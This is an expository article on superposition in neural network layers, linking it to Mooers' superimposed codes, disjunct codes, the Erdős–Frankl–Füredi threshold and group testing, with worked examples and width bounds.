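# Superimposed codes, group testing and Bloom filters as limits on what a neural network layer can hold and compute

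## Features, neurons and interference

In artificial neural networks, superposition is an arrangement in which one layer represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property has a pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. The scheme works because only a few properties are present at a time. Engineers and mathematicians studied much the same arrangement decades before anyone looked for it in neural networks. They recorded many subject headings on one punched card, found the few infected people in a large group by testing mixed blood samples, and stored large sets in small hash tables, which store each item at positions computed from the item itself. They derived limits on how many items such a scheme can hold and how reliably it can recover them. Some of those limits apply to neural networks as theorems, and others apply only by analogy.

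### Neurons and layers

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then usually applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

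A neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, computes a logical AND if both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. Its total is then −1, 0 or 1, so after the ReLU it outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. In a real network, training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's error on examples.

A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs on one input. A layer with n neurons has width n, so its activation vector is a point in n-dimensional space.

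### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The word has no settled definition, but for most of the theory it is enough to treat a feature as something that is on or off for each input. Here m is the number of features and k is the largest number that are on together. Features are sparse when k is far smaller than m. This seems to describe language fairly well, since any one passage touches on very few of the things a passage could be about.

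The current usage of "superposition" comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea further back, to work from 2016 and 2018 on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), which Chris Olah and others developed into a general hypothesis in 2020. Elhage and colleagues then demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

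The networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" encode m made-up feature values in an n-dimensional activation vector, then reconstruct the values from it. Each network gives every feature a direction, multiplies each direction by the feature's value, and adds the results to get the activation vector. To reconstruct a feature's value, it takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. With 20 features of decreasing importance and n = 5, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were nearly always on. As the features became sparser, it began to keep more than five by giving them overlapping directions, starting with pairs of exactly opposite directions.

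Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features that way. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network shared its neurons among more than 40 features. The researchers thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the tidy geometric shapes they found in small networks would occur there too.

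Coding theorists would call a feature's direction its codeword. A readout is the rule that recovers a feature's value from the activation vector. It is linear if it is a fixed weighted sum, like the dot product above. Interference is what the other active features add to that sum.

### Three features on two neurons

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, using codewords of length 1 set 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The dot product of any codeword with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

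| Active features | Activation vector | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is on alone, the interference on B and C is negative, so a ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are on together, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, so both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. A ReLU can't correct this error because it leaves positive values unchanged.

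Counting a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.25 still correctly identifies which features are on in all seven patterns with at most two active features. These patterns have distinct activation vectors, located at the origin and the corners of a hexagon. When all three features are active, the codewords sum to zero, which is also the activation vector when none are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell these two patterns apart.

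The same problem arises sooner when features have graded strengths. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these three directions to represent red, green and blue on two neurons. Dark red, at one-third strength, has the same position as salmon pink, which is full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If a colour may contain at most two of the three components, each point again represents only one colour, but salmon and white are excluded because they need all three.

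### Polysemantic neurons

In the example above, the first neuron responds to all three features. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, suppose two neurons hold two features with codewords (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the codewords are at right angles, so their dot product is zero and each feature can be read out without interference. Shi and colleagues use this case, a one-feature-per-neuron code rotated by 45 degrees, to argue for defining superposition by the features' directions. Under their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder still recovers each of them to a stated accuracy.

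Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The same survey describes such models, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training left them there. Finding many neurons that respond to unrelated things is therefore only weak evidence of superposition. Recovering more features than the layer has neurons would be stronger evidence.

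### Storage, readout and computation

"How many features fit in a layer?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ a great deal.

Storage concerns whether a decoder with unlimited time and full knowledge of the codewords could determine from the activation vector which features are active. Readout concerns whether a simple fixed rule can recover each feature, typically one weighted sum per feature, perhaps with a threshold. This matters inside the network because a neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum and one ReLU. Computation concerns whether a layer can produce new features from features in superposition, such as the AND of two features, which is on exactly when both are on.

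The table shows that storage and readout differ. When A and B are active, the activation vector identifies the pair, but the plain dot product is off by half. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out that researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, have often treated storage and readout as equivalent, and they prove that requiring a linear readout substantially increases the number of neurons needed. Computation differs from both, because a code can preserve its inputs perfectly without making any of their ANDs available.

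### Worst case and typical case

A layer closer to practical size might have m = 1,000,000 features, with at most k = 20 active at once. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Suppose all million codewords have length 1 and the dot product of any two lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

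When a feature is off, each of the 20 active features changes its readout by at most 0.05. If all 20 contributions are +0.05, they add up to 1, and the feature looks fully on. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22, which is well under a threshold of 0.5. Edmonds (2024) derives both figures in general form in *Random Superposition*. With k active features and pairwise overlaps of at most δ, the error can reach δk, but it is usually of order δ√k. Guaranteeing that all million readouts are correct at once still requires smaller overlaps, because a few of them will have errors well above the typical size.

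A worst-case guarantee holds for every possible set of k active features, while a typical-case guarantee holds with high probability, either for a random set or for one fixed set when the codewords are drawn at random. A k-disjunct code, the classical design for on/off neurons, gives a worst-case guarantee. When two papers seem to contradict each other about how wide a layer must be, it is often just because their results use different guarantees.

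Most such results use the symbols O and Ω. A width of O(k log m) suffices for a task if some constant multiple of k log m neurons is enough when the numbers are large. A task requires a width of Ω(k log m) if every design for it needs at least some constant multiple of k log m neurons.

### The counting bound

The simplest limit on storage comes from counting. If each neuron is either on or off, a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states. There are (m choose k) ways to choose which k of m features are active. If there are more of these sets than states, at least two sets must share a state, and no decoder can tell them apart. To represent every set distinctly, the layer therefore needs at least log₂(m choose k) bits, or that many neurons.

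Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, give this argument for pooled blood tests, where each test returns one bit and the task is to identify k infected people out of m. Nothing in it concerns blood, so it transfers to on/off neurons as a proof. They also give the standard estimate of the binomial coefficient, with e ≈ 2.718:

(m/k)ᵏ ≤ (m choose k) ≤ (em/k)ᵏ

Taking base-2 logarithms puts the bound between k log₂(m/k) and about k log₂(m/k) + 1.44k bits. For a million features with 20 active, that range is 312 to 341 bits, and the exact value rounds up to 338. There are so few sets with under 20 active features by comparison that including them does not change the rounded figure.

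Recording which 20 of a million features are active takes at least 338 on/off neurons, compared with a million if each feature has its own neuron. Tolerating occasional mistakes barely reduces the number needed. Aldridge and colleagues show that the chance of identifying a randomly chosen set of active features is at most the number of states the neurons can take divided by the number of possible sets. With 328 neurons, ten fewer than the minimum, that chance is already below 1 in 700.

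A real neuron outputs a number, which can carry more information than a single bit. If a layer can reliably distinguish 16 levels of each neuron's output, each neuron holds four bits and the minimum falls to 85 neurons. With unlimited precision there would be no minimum, since a single real number can encode anything in its digits. Lower bounds on width therefore need some assumption about precision, noise or the decoder. Elhage and colleagues obtain a lower bound of the same form, Ω(k log(m/k)) neurons, by citing a theorem from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a few weighted sums. The bound applies to their toy model when the reconstruction is accurate and the codewords are suitably spread out. Compressed sensing also gives a matching upper bound of O(k log(m/k)) neurons if the decoder may solve an optimisation problem for each input.

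How fast this bound grows with m depends on whether k grows too. Doubling m to two million while k stays at 20 raises the bound from 338 bits to 358. If k doubles as well, the bound roughly doubles, to 679 bits. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that, under their own bound, the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its width when each feature is on for a fixed fraction of inputs.

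There are many more pairwise ANDs to compute than features to hold. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and when 20 features are active, 190 of the corresponding ANDs are true.

### Sparse dictionaries

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network is doing from its internals, usually know neither the features nor their codewords. They estimate them by learning a sparse dictionary, a list of directions from which each activation vector can be rebuilt as a sum of a few entries. The dictionary typically has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose standard encoder computes one weighted sum per entry, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinearity such as a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features because it would help researchers argue that a network has no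 mechanism for some harmful behaviour. Limits on storage affect how long such a list might have to be, and limits on readout affect whether this kind of encoder can find everything on it. Vompa (2026) argues in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that language models can pack features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read, in which case a feature could be missing from the dictionary but still present in the layer.

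## Superimposed codes: reading any small set of active features without error

In 1947 Calvin Mooers, an American pioneer of searching documents by machine, devised Zatocoding, a way to index a library on notched cards. Each document had a card with a row of positions along one edge, typically 40. Each subject, such as "camera", had a code of four positions, which Mooers picked at random by drawing numbered balls. The indexer cut a notch at every position belonging to any of the document's subjects, so the codes were superimposed in the same row. To find documents about cameras, an operator stood the pack on a grid of pins at the four "camera" positions. Cards with notches at all four dropped slightly, and the operator lifted the others away.

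Mooers calculated that a card is used most efficiently when about half its positions are notched, which on a 40-position card happens after about seven subjects. A card can also drop by accident, if the notches for its other subjects happen to include all four positions of the subject being searched for. On a half-notched card, the chance of this is about 1 in 16 for any one subject. Mooers expected people to search for three subjects at once, which takes about 12 pins, so a search of 4,000 cards turns up about one unwanted card. That is good enough for finding documents, but anyone who used the notches alone to work out which of 1,000 subjects a card had would get the seven right ones and around 60 wrong ones.

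In a neural network layer, a position on the card corresponds to a neuron, a subject to a feature, the subject's code to the feature's codeword, and a card to the activation vector for one input. Cutting a notch twice leaves a single notch, so a card records the union of its subjects' codes. The translation therefore assumes that a neuron is on if at least one active feature has it in its codeword, and that its output doesn't depend on how many do. This is a large assumption, because real neurons add up their inputs, and some of the results below fail for them.

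### Disjunct and separable codes

A random code will usually contain a few bad combinations. In *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, Kautz and Singleton (1964) looked for codes with none, provided that no document had more than a fixed number of subjects. They had in mind vocabularies of 1,000 to 10,000 subjects, with a maximum of 5 to 15 per document.

A set of codewords covers another codeword if every neuron in that codeword also belongs to at least one codeword in the set. A code is k-disjunct if no k codewords cover any other. Equivalently, in any group of k + 1 features, each feature has at least one neuron that none of the others uses. Kautz and Singleton called such codes "zero-false-drop". Mizunuma and Fujiwara (2026) note in *Asymptotic Rate Bounds and Constructions for the Inclusive Variant of Disjunct Matrices* that coding theorists call them superimposed codes, combinatorialists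 call them cover-free families, and group-testing researchers call them disjunct matrices.

We can decode a k-disjunct code in one pass by checking, for each feature, whether all the neurons in its codeword are on. An active feature always passes because it turns those neurons on itself. If at most k features are active, every inactive feature fails, because the active features' codewords together can't cover its codeword. A single ReLU neuron in the next layer can do this check for one feature. It works like the two-input AND, but with a weight of 1 on each of the codeword's w neurons and a bias of −(w − 1).

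A weaker property is enough if the decoder can do more work. A code is k-separable if any two different sets of at most k features turn on different sets of neurons. For example, suppose five neurons form a ring and each of five features turns on a pair of neighbours: {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5} and {5,1}. Every set of at most two features turns on a different set of neurons, so the code is 2-separable. But when {5,1} and {2,3} are active, neurons 1 and 2 are both on, and the simple check wrongly reports {1,2} as well. A decoder that considers only sets of at most two features can still find the right pair by comparing all the possibilities. For large separable codes, the fastest known general decoders take exponential time.

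Kautz and Singleton proved that the two properties are nearly the same. Every k-disjunct code is k-separable, since the one-pass check recovers the active set. Conversely, every k-separable code is (k − 1)-disjunct. If some k − 1 codewords together covered another one, activating that codeword's feature too would leave the pattern unchanged, so two different sets of at most k features would produce the same pattern. In this model, a code that stores any set of up to 20 active features well enough for a decoder with unlimited computation to identify it therefore also lets the simple check read any set of up to 19.

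### 343 features on 49 neurons

A code is k-disjunct if every codeword has w neurons, any two codewords share at most s neurons, and w is larger than ks. Any k other codewords can then cover at most ks of a codeword's neurons, leaving at least one uncovered. Kautz and Singleton used polynomials to construct large codes with small overlaps.

The numbers 0 to 6 form a field when addition and multiplication wrap round at 7, so that 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 5. In a field, ordinary algebra works, including division. There are 7³ = 343 polynomials of the form ax² + bx + c over this field, and each represents a feature. The 49 neurons are arranged in seven blocks of seven, with one block for each input x and one neuron in each block for each possible value of the polynomial. A feature's codeword contains one neuron per block, the one that matches its polynomial's value at that x.

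Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two inputs, because their difference has at most two roots. This gives s = 2, with w = 7. Any three other codewords therefore cover at most six of a codeword's seven neurons, so the check correctly reads any set of up to three active features.

With four active features, it can fail. The table gives the values of five polynomials, and each column shows which neuron each feature uses in one block.

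| Feature | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5x + 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 2x + 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, at least one of the lower four rows matches the value of x². If those four features are active and x² is not, all seven neurons for x² are still on, so the check gives a false positive.

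Raising the degree of the polynomials increases the number of features but reduces how many can be active at once. With polynomials of degree at most 3, the same 49 neurons hold 2,401 features but guarantee correct reading only when at most two are active. With degree at most 1, they hold 49 features and guarantee correct reading with up to six active. Allowing fewer active features can also make reading tolerant of noise. If at most two of the 343 features are active, an inactive feature has at most four of its seven neurons on. Reading a feature as active when at least six of its neurons are on, rather than all seven, then gives the right answer even if any one neuron is in the wrong state.

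For larger layers, use polynomials of degree at most d over a field of q elements, where q is a power of a prime and is larger than kd. Evaluating them at kd + 1 inputs gives a k-disjunct code with

n = q(kd + 1) neurons and m = q^(d+1) features.

For the earlier case of a million features with 20 active at once, q = 61 and d = 3 are enough. The code uses 61² = 3,721 neurons and has room for 61⁴ (about 13.8 million) features.

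### Codes drawn at random

Random codes can also be free of false positives if they are long enough, and the argument shows how the necessary width grows. Include each neuron in each codeword independently with probability p. Now fix one feature and k others. A given neuron distinguishes the feature from the others if it belongs to the feature's codeword and to none of theirs, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The k others cover the feature only if all n neurons fail to distinguish it, and the probability of that is

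(1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ.

There are m × (m − 1 choose k) ways to choose a feature and k others. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these choices fails is at most the number of choices times the probability above. If this product is below 1, there is a code for which no choice fails. Setting p = 1/(k + 1) maximizes p(1 − p)ᵏ, making it at least 1/(e(k + 1)). The logarithm of the number of choices is at most (k + 1) ln m, so a width of about e(k + 1)² ln m, or O(k² log m), is enough.

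One factor of k arises because codewords must be sparse enough that k of them together leave enough neurons off. The other comes from the number of possible active sets, which grows roughly like mᵏ. A guarantee that covers only most active sets needs far fewer neurons because it mostly avoids the second factor.

For a million features and k = 20, the random code needs about 13,700 neurons by the union bound, nearly four times as many as the polynomial code. The random code's width grows more slowly with m, but at k = 20 it doesn't need fewer neurons than the polynomial code until m reaches about 10⁴⁵. So for any plausible neural network, the O(k² log m) formula is a poor guide to the width that the best known codes need.

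The random argument can be improved by generating more codewords than needed and deleting one from each bad combination, so that a few failures in the initial draw don't matter. Mizunuma and Fujiwara do this for a stricter kind of code. *Ultra-Resilient Superimposed Codes* (De Marco and Kowalski, 2025) reports that the best known existence bound is O(k² log(m/k)), and that Porat and Rothschild found the first polynomial-time method for constructing codes of length O(k² log m). It also describes codes that still work when only a fraction α of the neurons that set a codeword apart are reliable. For these codes, the known lower bound on width grows roughly in proportion to (k/α)², so halving α roughly quadruples the bound.

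### Why the width must grow almost as fast as k²

In 1982 D'yachkov and Rykov proved that every k-disjunct code needs Ω(k² log m / log k) neurons when m is large. This is within a factor of log k of what random codes achieve, so no design can do much better. Their proof was complicated. Ruszinkó's *On the upper bound of the size of the r-cover-free families* (1994) gave a combinatorial proof, and Füredi's *On r-Cover-free Families* (1996) shortened the argument to less than two pages.

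Füredi's proof starts by choosing a whole number t. Call a group of t neurons a signature of a feature if the feature's codeword is the only one that contains the whole group. For each feature that has a signature, take one of its signatures. For each feature whose codeword has fewer than t neurons, take the codeword itself. None of the groups taken can contain another, so by a classical theorem there are at most (n choose t) of them.

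Each remaining feature has a codeword of at least t neurons and no signature. Suppose we remove from one of these codewords every neuron that also belongs to at least one of i other codewords. More than t(k − i) neurons must be left. If t(k − i) or fewer were left, k − i groups of t neurons from the codeword could cover them. No such group is a signature, so each would lie inside some other codeword. Counting the first i, at most k other codewords would then cover the feature, which a k-disjunct code doesn't allow.

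Now suppose there were k + 1 of these features. Go through them in order, counting only the neurons that the earlier ones don't use. The first contributes at least tk + 1 neurons, the second at least t(k − 1) + 1, and so on down to 1. The total is at least tk(k + 1)/2 + k + 1. If t is (n − k) divided by k(k + 1)/2, rounded up, this total is more than n, which is impossible. So there are at most k features of this kind, and

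m ≤ k + (n choose t).

Since t is about 2n/k², taking logarithms gives a width of at least about k² log₂ m / (4 log₂ k) when m and k are large. *Cover-Free Families on Graphs* (Parida and Moura, 2026) lists the constants from the different proofs: about 1/2 from D'yachkov and Rykov, which is the strongest, 1/4 from Füredi, and 1/8 from Ruszinkó.

Nobody knows whether the minimum number of neurons includes the remaining factor of log k. *Disjoint pairs in set systems and combinatorics of low rank matrices* (2024) describes the maximum size of these codes as a long-standing open problem. Even for k = 2, Parida and Moura can only place the minimum between 3.1 log₂ m and 5.5 log₂ m neurons for large m.

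In the running example, with 440 neurons and k = 20, the exact form of Füredi's inequality has t = 2 and limits the layer to 96,600 features. A million features therefore need at least 441 neurons.

| One million features, any 20 active | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Counting bound for any on/off code | at least 338 |
| Füredi's inequality for 20-disjunct codes | at least 441 |
| Polynomial code with q = 61 | 3,721 are enough |
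| Random code, by the union bound | about 13,700 are enough |
| One neuron per feature | 1,000,000 |

### The width at which superposition starts to pay

Giving each feature its own neuron is a k-disjunct code for every k, and it holds exactly n features in a layer of n neurons. The smallest n for which some k-disjunct code holds more than n features is a threshold, T(k), that Paul Erdős, Péter Frankl and Zoltán Füredi studied in 1985. Every wider layer can also hold more features than it has neurons, because each added neuron makes room for at least one more feature.

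Straight lines give an upper bound on T(k). On the 49-neuron layer, the polynomials of degree at most 1 are the 49 non-vertical lines. Adding the seven vertical lines, each consisting of all the neurons in one block, gives 56 codewords of seven neurons each. Any two codewords share at most one neuron, so no six of them can cover another. These lines form an affine plane. An affine plane with q² points and q² + q lines exists for every prime power q, so T(k) is at most q² for any prime power q above k. Kautz and Singleton had already published the case q = 3, which has 12 codewords on nine neurons and allows any two features to be active.

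Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured that T(k) is close to k² for large k, and more strongly that it is at least (k + 1)² for every k. For decades the proved lower bounds stayed well below k², and the best one before 2026, by Shangguan and Ge, was about 0.86k².

In October 2026 two papers settled both conjectures. In *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (2026), Huang and Liu proved that T(k) ≥ k² + k + 2. Their method counts private pairs, which are pairs of neurons that occur together in only one codeword. If every codeword had at least k(k + 1)/2 private pairs, the bound would follow, because n neurons form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Some codewords can have fewer, so Huang and Liu find other pairs to make up the shortfall and show that these don't overlap too much. Their result settled the conjecture for large k but left the stronger one open.

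Hu and Zhang (2026) then proved in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* that T(k) ≥ (k + 1)² for every k. When k + 1 is a prime power, the affine plane matches this bound, so T(k) is exactly (k + 1)².

Their proof treats codewords as vectors of zeros and ones. More than n vectors in n dimensions must be linearly dependent. Since no codeword has negative entries, there are two non-empty, disjoint groups of codewords, P and Q, with positive weights that make their weighted sums equal. P denotes the group with the larger total weight, or either group if the totals are equal. Both groups use the same neurons, so the codewords in Q together cover every codeword in P. Because the code is k-disjunct, Q must contain at least k + 1 codewords.

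Hu and Zhang then prove an inequality about covers. Let p be the probability that a codeword drawn from Q, in proportion to its weight, contains a particular neuron. For any codeword in P, the sum of 1/p over its neurons is at least (k + 1)². In the simplest case, the codeword has k + 1 neurons, each in a different codeword of Q that is drawn with probability 1/(k + 1), so the sum is k + 1 terms of k + 1 each. Hu and Zhang take the weighted average of the inequality over all codewords in P. The factors of p cancel because each neuron has the same total weight in P as in Q, which gives n ≥ (k + 1)².

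For a layer that must handle any 20 active features, T(20) is therefore at least 441. It is at most 23² = 529, because 23 is the next prime power above 20. With fewer than T(20) neurons, error-free storage of this kind can't hold more features than there are neurons. The maximum on 440 neurons is thus 440 features, whereas Füredi's inequality allowed up to 96,600.

By the same result, a layer of 4,096 on/off neurons can represent without error more features than it has neurons only if at most 63 features are active at once. At that limit, the affine plane gives only 64 more features than neurons. Mooers had to accept errors for the same reason. With seven subjects on a card, an error-free code needs at least 64 positions to have more subjects than positions, and his card had 40. An error-free vocabulary for that card could have had at most 40 subjects instead of 1,000.

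### Neurons that add

All these bounds are proved for neurons that compute a union. The constructions carry over to a real layer more easily than the impossibility results do.

Suppose features are still on or off and codewords still consist of zeros and ones, but each neuron now outputs the number of active features that use it. The neurons with nonzero outputs form the union, so a decoder can ignore the counts and proceed as before. The 49-neuron code can also be read directly from the counts. The outputs of a feature's seven neurons add up to at least 7 if the feature is active, and to at most 6 if it is inactive and at most three others are active, so a weighted sum with a threshold of 6.5 reads every feature correctly. This guarantee fails for graded features, because the total for a feature at half strength may be only 3.5, which is less than the 6 that three other features can produce.

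The lower bounds don't carry over to sums, because a sum contains more information than a union. For two active features, the threshold T(2) is 9, so no layer with fewer than nine on/off neurons can hold more features than it has neurons. But in the earlier example, codewords with fractional and negative entries let two neurons hold three features, and any two active features could be identified. *Superimposed Codes in R^n* (Ericson and Györfi, 1988) studies the general version. Its codewords are unit vectors that add, and the sums for any two different sets of at most k codewords must be at least a fixed distance apart, which allows for some noise. For large k, the required width is of order k log m / log k, which for fixed m grows a little more slowly than k.

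That saving assumes a decoder that can search through the possible sets. Garg and colleagues prove that fixed linear readouts bring back a factor of nearly k².

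## Group testing: how far typical-case guarantees lower the cost

In 1943 the US Army was screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis with a blood test that nearly always came back negative. Robert Dorfman pointed out that mixing samples would save most of the work. His scheme divides m people into pools, tests each pool once, and then individually tests everyone in the positive pools. If k people are infected, the best pool size is √(m/k), and the scheme takes at most 2√(mk) tests. For a million people with 20 infected, each pool holds about 224 people, and the scheme takes 4,472 pool tests and about as many individual tests, or roughly 8,900 in all. Aldridge and colleagues report that Dorfman's scheme was the most widely used pooling method during the Covid-19 pandemic. The University of Cambridge, for example, pooled its students by social bubble, with about eight in each.

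Dorfman's second round depends on the results of the first. A neural network layer is closer to non-adaptive group testing, in which the tester fixes all the pools before seeing any results. A pool corresponds to a neuron, a person to a feature, and an infected person to an active feature. A feature's codeword is the set of pools that contain the corresponding person's blood. If the neurons compute a union, finding the active features is the same problem as finding the infected people, so theorems about pools also apply to these neurons.

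### Clearing everyone in a negative pool

The simplest decoder clears every person who is in a negative pool and declares the rest infected. It is the same check that reads a disjunct code. Aldridge and colleagues give a small example, which translates to seven features on five neurons:

| Neuron | Features that use it | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, F | off |
| 2 | A, B, D, G | on |
| 3 | A, E | off |
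| 4 | B, C, E, F | on |
| 5 | A, C, D, F | on |

Neuron 1 is off, which rules out A, C and F. Neuron 3 is off, which also rules out E. The decoder therefore labels B, D and G active. If only B and D are active, G is a false positive, because B or D turns on its one neuron. Elimination never misses an active feature, so its only errors are false positives.

A second pass can remove some of them. Neuron 4 is on, and B is the only one of its features that the first pass didn't rule out, so B must be active. Neuron 5 shows in the same way that D is active. No neuron shows that G is active, so the decoder declares it inactive. This two-pass decoder never gives a false positive but can miss an active feature. It is also harder to build into a network, because the second pass needs the elimination results for all the other features first.

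### The cost of elimination

Take the earlier random code, in which each feature uses each neuron independently with probability p. For a fixed set of k active features, the chance that no neuron clears a given inactive feature is (1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ, as before. Since there are fewer than m inactive features, the expected number of false positives is at most

m(1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ.

With p at about 1/k, p(1 − p)ᵏ is again about 1/(ek), so the expected number of errors falls to about 1 when n reaches ek ln m. For a million features with 20 active, this is about 750 neurons. Aldridge and colleagues show that as m grows, the chance of an error tends to zero if n is any fixed percentage above ek ln m, and to one if it is any fixed percentage below.

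At the size of the running example, the change is more gradual. With 751 neurons, there is about one false positive on average. It takes 1,018 neurons to bring the chance of any false positive below 1%, and about every 127 neurons after that reduce the chance by a factor of ten.

Better codes and decoders somewhat reduce the number of neurons needed. If every codeword has exactly 20 neurons, instead of a random number, and about half of all neurons are on, the decoder fails to eliminate an inactive feature about once in 2²⁰ (a million) times. This takes about 575 neurons. With the original random code, the second pass reduces the number needed to about ek ln(m/k) when k is below √m, which is about 590 neurons here. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a bound of similar form for features stored as directions and read through a ReLU. With suitable codewords, a layer can handle random sets of up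 to order n/log m active features.

### Where the factor of k goes

For a disjunct code, the union bound must cover every choice of a feature and k others, which adds a second factor of k. For a typical-case guarantee, the active set is already fixed, so the bound covers only the m features, and the number of tests needed falls from about ek² ln m to about ek ln m.

Some active sets still cause errors. In the 1,018-neuron code, a typical codeword has about 48 neurons, which we can divide into 16 groups of three. Each group also appears in about 108 other codewords, since a million divided by 21³ is 108. For nearly every feature, someone who knows the code can therefore pick 16 others, one for each group, that together cover its codeword. But fewer than 1% of random active sets cause any error. Aldridge and colleagues describe a worst-case guarantee as protection against an adversary who studies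 the pools and then chooses whom to infect.

With rare failures allowed, on/off neurons can reach the counting bound in the limit of large m, provided k grows no faster than about m^0.41. For the running example, the bound is 338 neurons. A polynomial-time decoder achieves this limit with a *spatially coupled* code, which arranges features and neurons in groups around a ring so that each feature uses neurons only in nearby groups. The decoder reads a few groups first, with the help of extra neurons, and uses the results to read the next ones. Aldridge and colleagues know of no experiments with it at practical sizes. For ordinary random codes, they describe evidence, though no proof, that polynomial-time decoders need about 1.44 times as many neurons as the counting bound when active features are very sparse.

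### Pools that return a count

In quantitative group testing, each test counts the infected people in its pool, so a test corresponds to a neuron that adds. These pool designs work in a layer if the decoder can tell neighbouring counts apart.

When k is a fixed power of m, the smallest sufficient number of non-adaptive tests is about 2k ln(m/k)/ln k. This gives about 144 neurons for the running example, although 20 active features is few for a formula that holds in the limit. A count between 0 and 20 can carry at most 4.4 bits, but it carries only about 3.2 if the neuron uses a random half of the features, because the count is then usually close to 10. The factor of 2 arises because, for large k, a count carries about half the bits that its full range would allow.

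Hahn-Klimroth and Müller found a polynomial-time decoder that also uses spatial coupling and needs only a constant factor more tests than this minimum. Noise generally increases the number of tests needed for exact recovery by more than a constant factor. The lower bound applies only to weights of 0 and 1.

Neurons that report how many of their features are active have the biggest advantage over on/off neurons when a fixed fraction of all m features is active. On/off neurons then gain essentially nothing from superposition, because identifying the active set exactly takes nearly one neuron per feature, even if the decoder is allowed to fail on a fixed share of inputs. With counts, on the order of m/log m neurons are enough. *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (Tan, Pascual Cobo and Venkataramanan, 2024) gives an efficient decoder that recovers almost all of the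 set from a number of tests that grows more slowly than m, and its accuracy declines gradually as noise increases.

### Pools with a higher threshold

A ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −(t − 1) outputs a positive value only if at least t of its features are active. In threshold group testing, a pool tests positive if it contains at least t infected people. The neuron gives more information than the pool, because its output also shows how far the count exceeds the threshold. Designs for threshold pools therefore also work for ReLU neurons, but lower bounds on the number of pools don't apply to the number of neurons.

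A higher threshold need not require more tests. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) describes two ways to turn threshold pools into ordinary ones. The tester can add t − 1 known infected people to every pool, or include every person t times. In a network, adding infected people amounts to raising the bias to zero, and repeating each person amounts to multiplying the weights by t.

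Higher thresholds can also reduce the number of neurons needed. For random codes in which each feature uses the same number of neurons, van der Hofstad and colleagues find that the exact limiting number is ck ln(m/k), and they give a formula for c. They prove the result for t = 2, but for larger t it depends on an unproved inequality. When k is below about m^0.41, the number needed equals the counting bound at every threshold. Above that, higher thresholds need fewer neurons. For a million features with 1,000 active, the formula gives about 14,400 neurons for ordinary pools, 10,900 for t = 2 and 10,000 for t = 10.

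The reason is that a feature affects a pool's result only when exactly t − 1 of the pool's other features are active. The best pools for a high threshold contain about t active features on average, so the number of pools each feature belongs to grows roughly in proportion to t. The chance that the feature affects any one pool's result falls only in proportion to 1/√t, so each feature affects more results overall.

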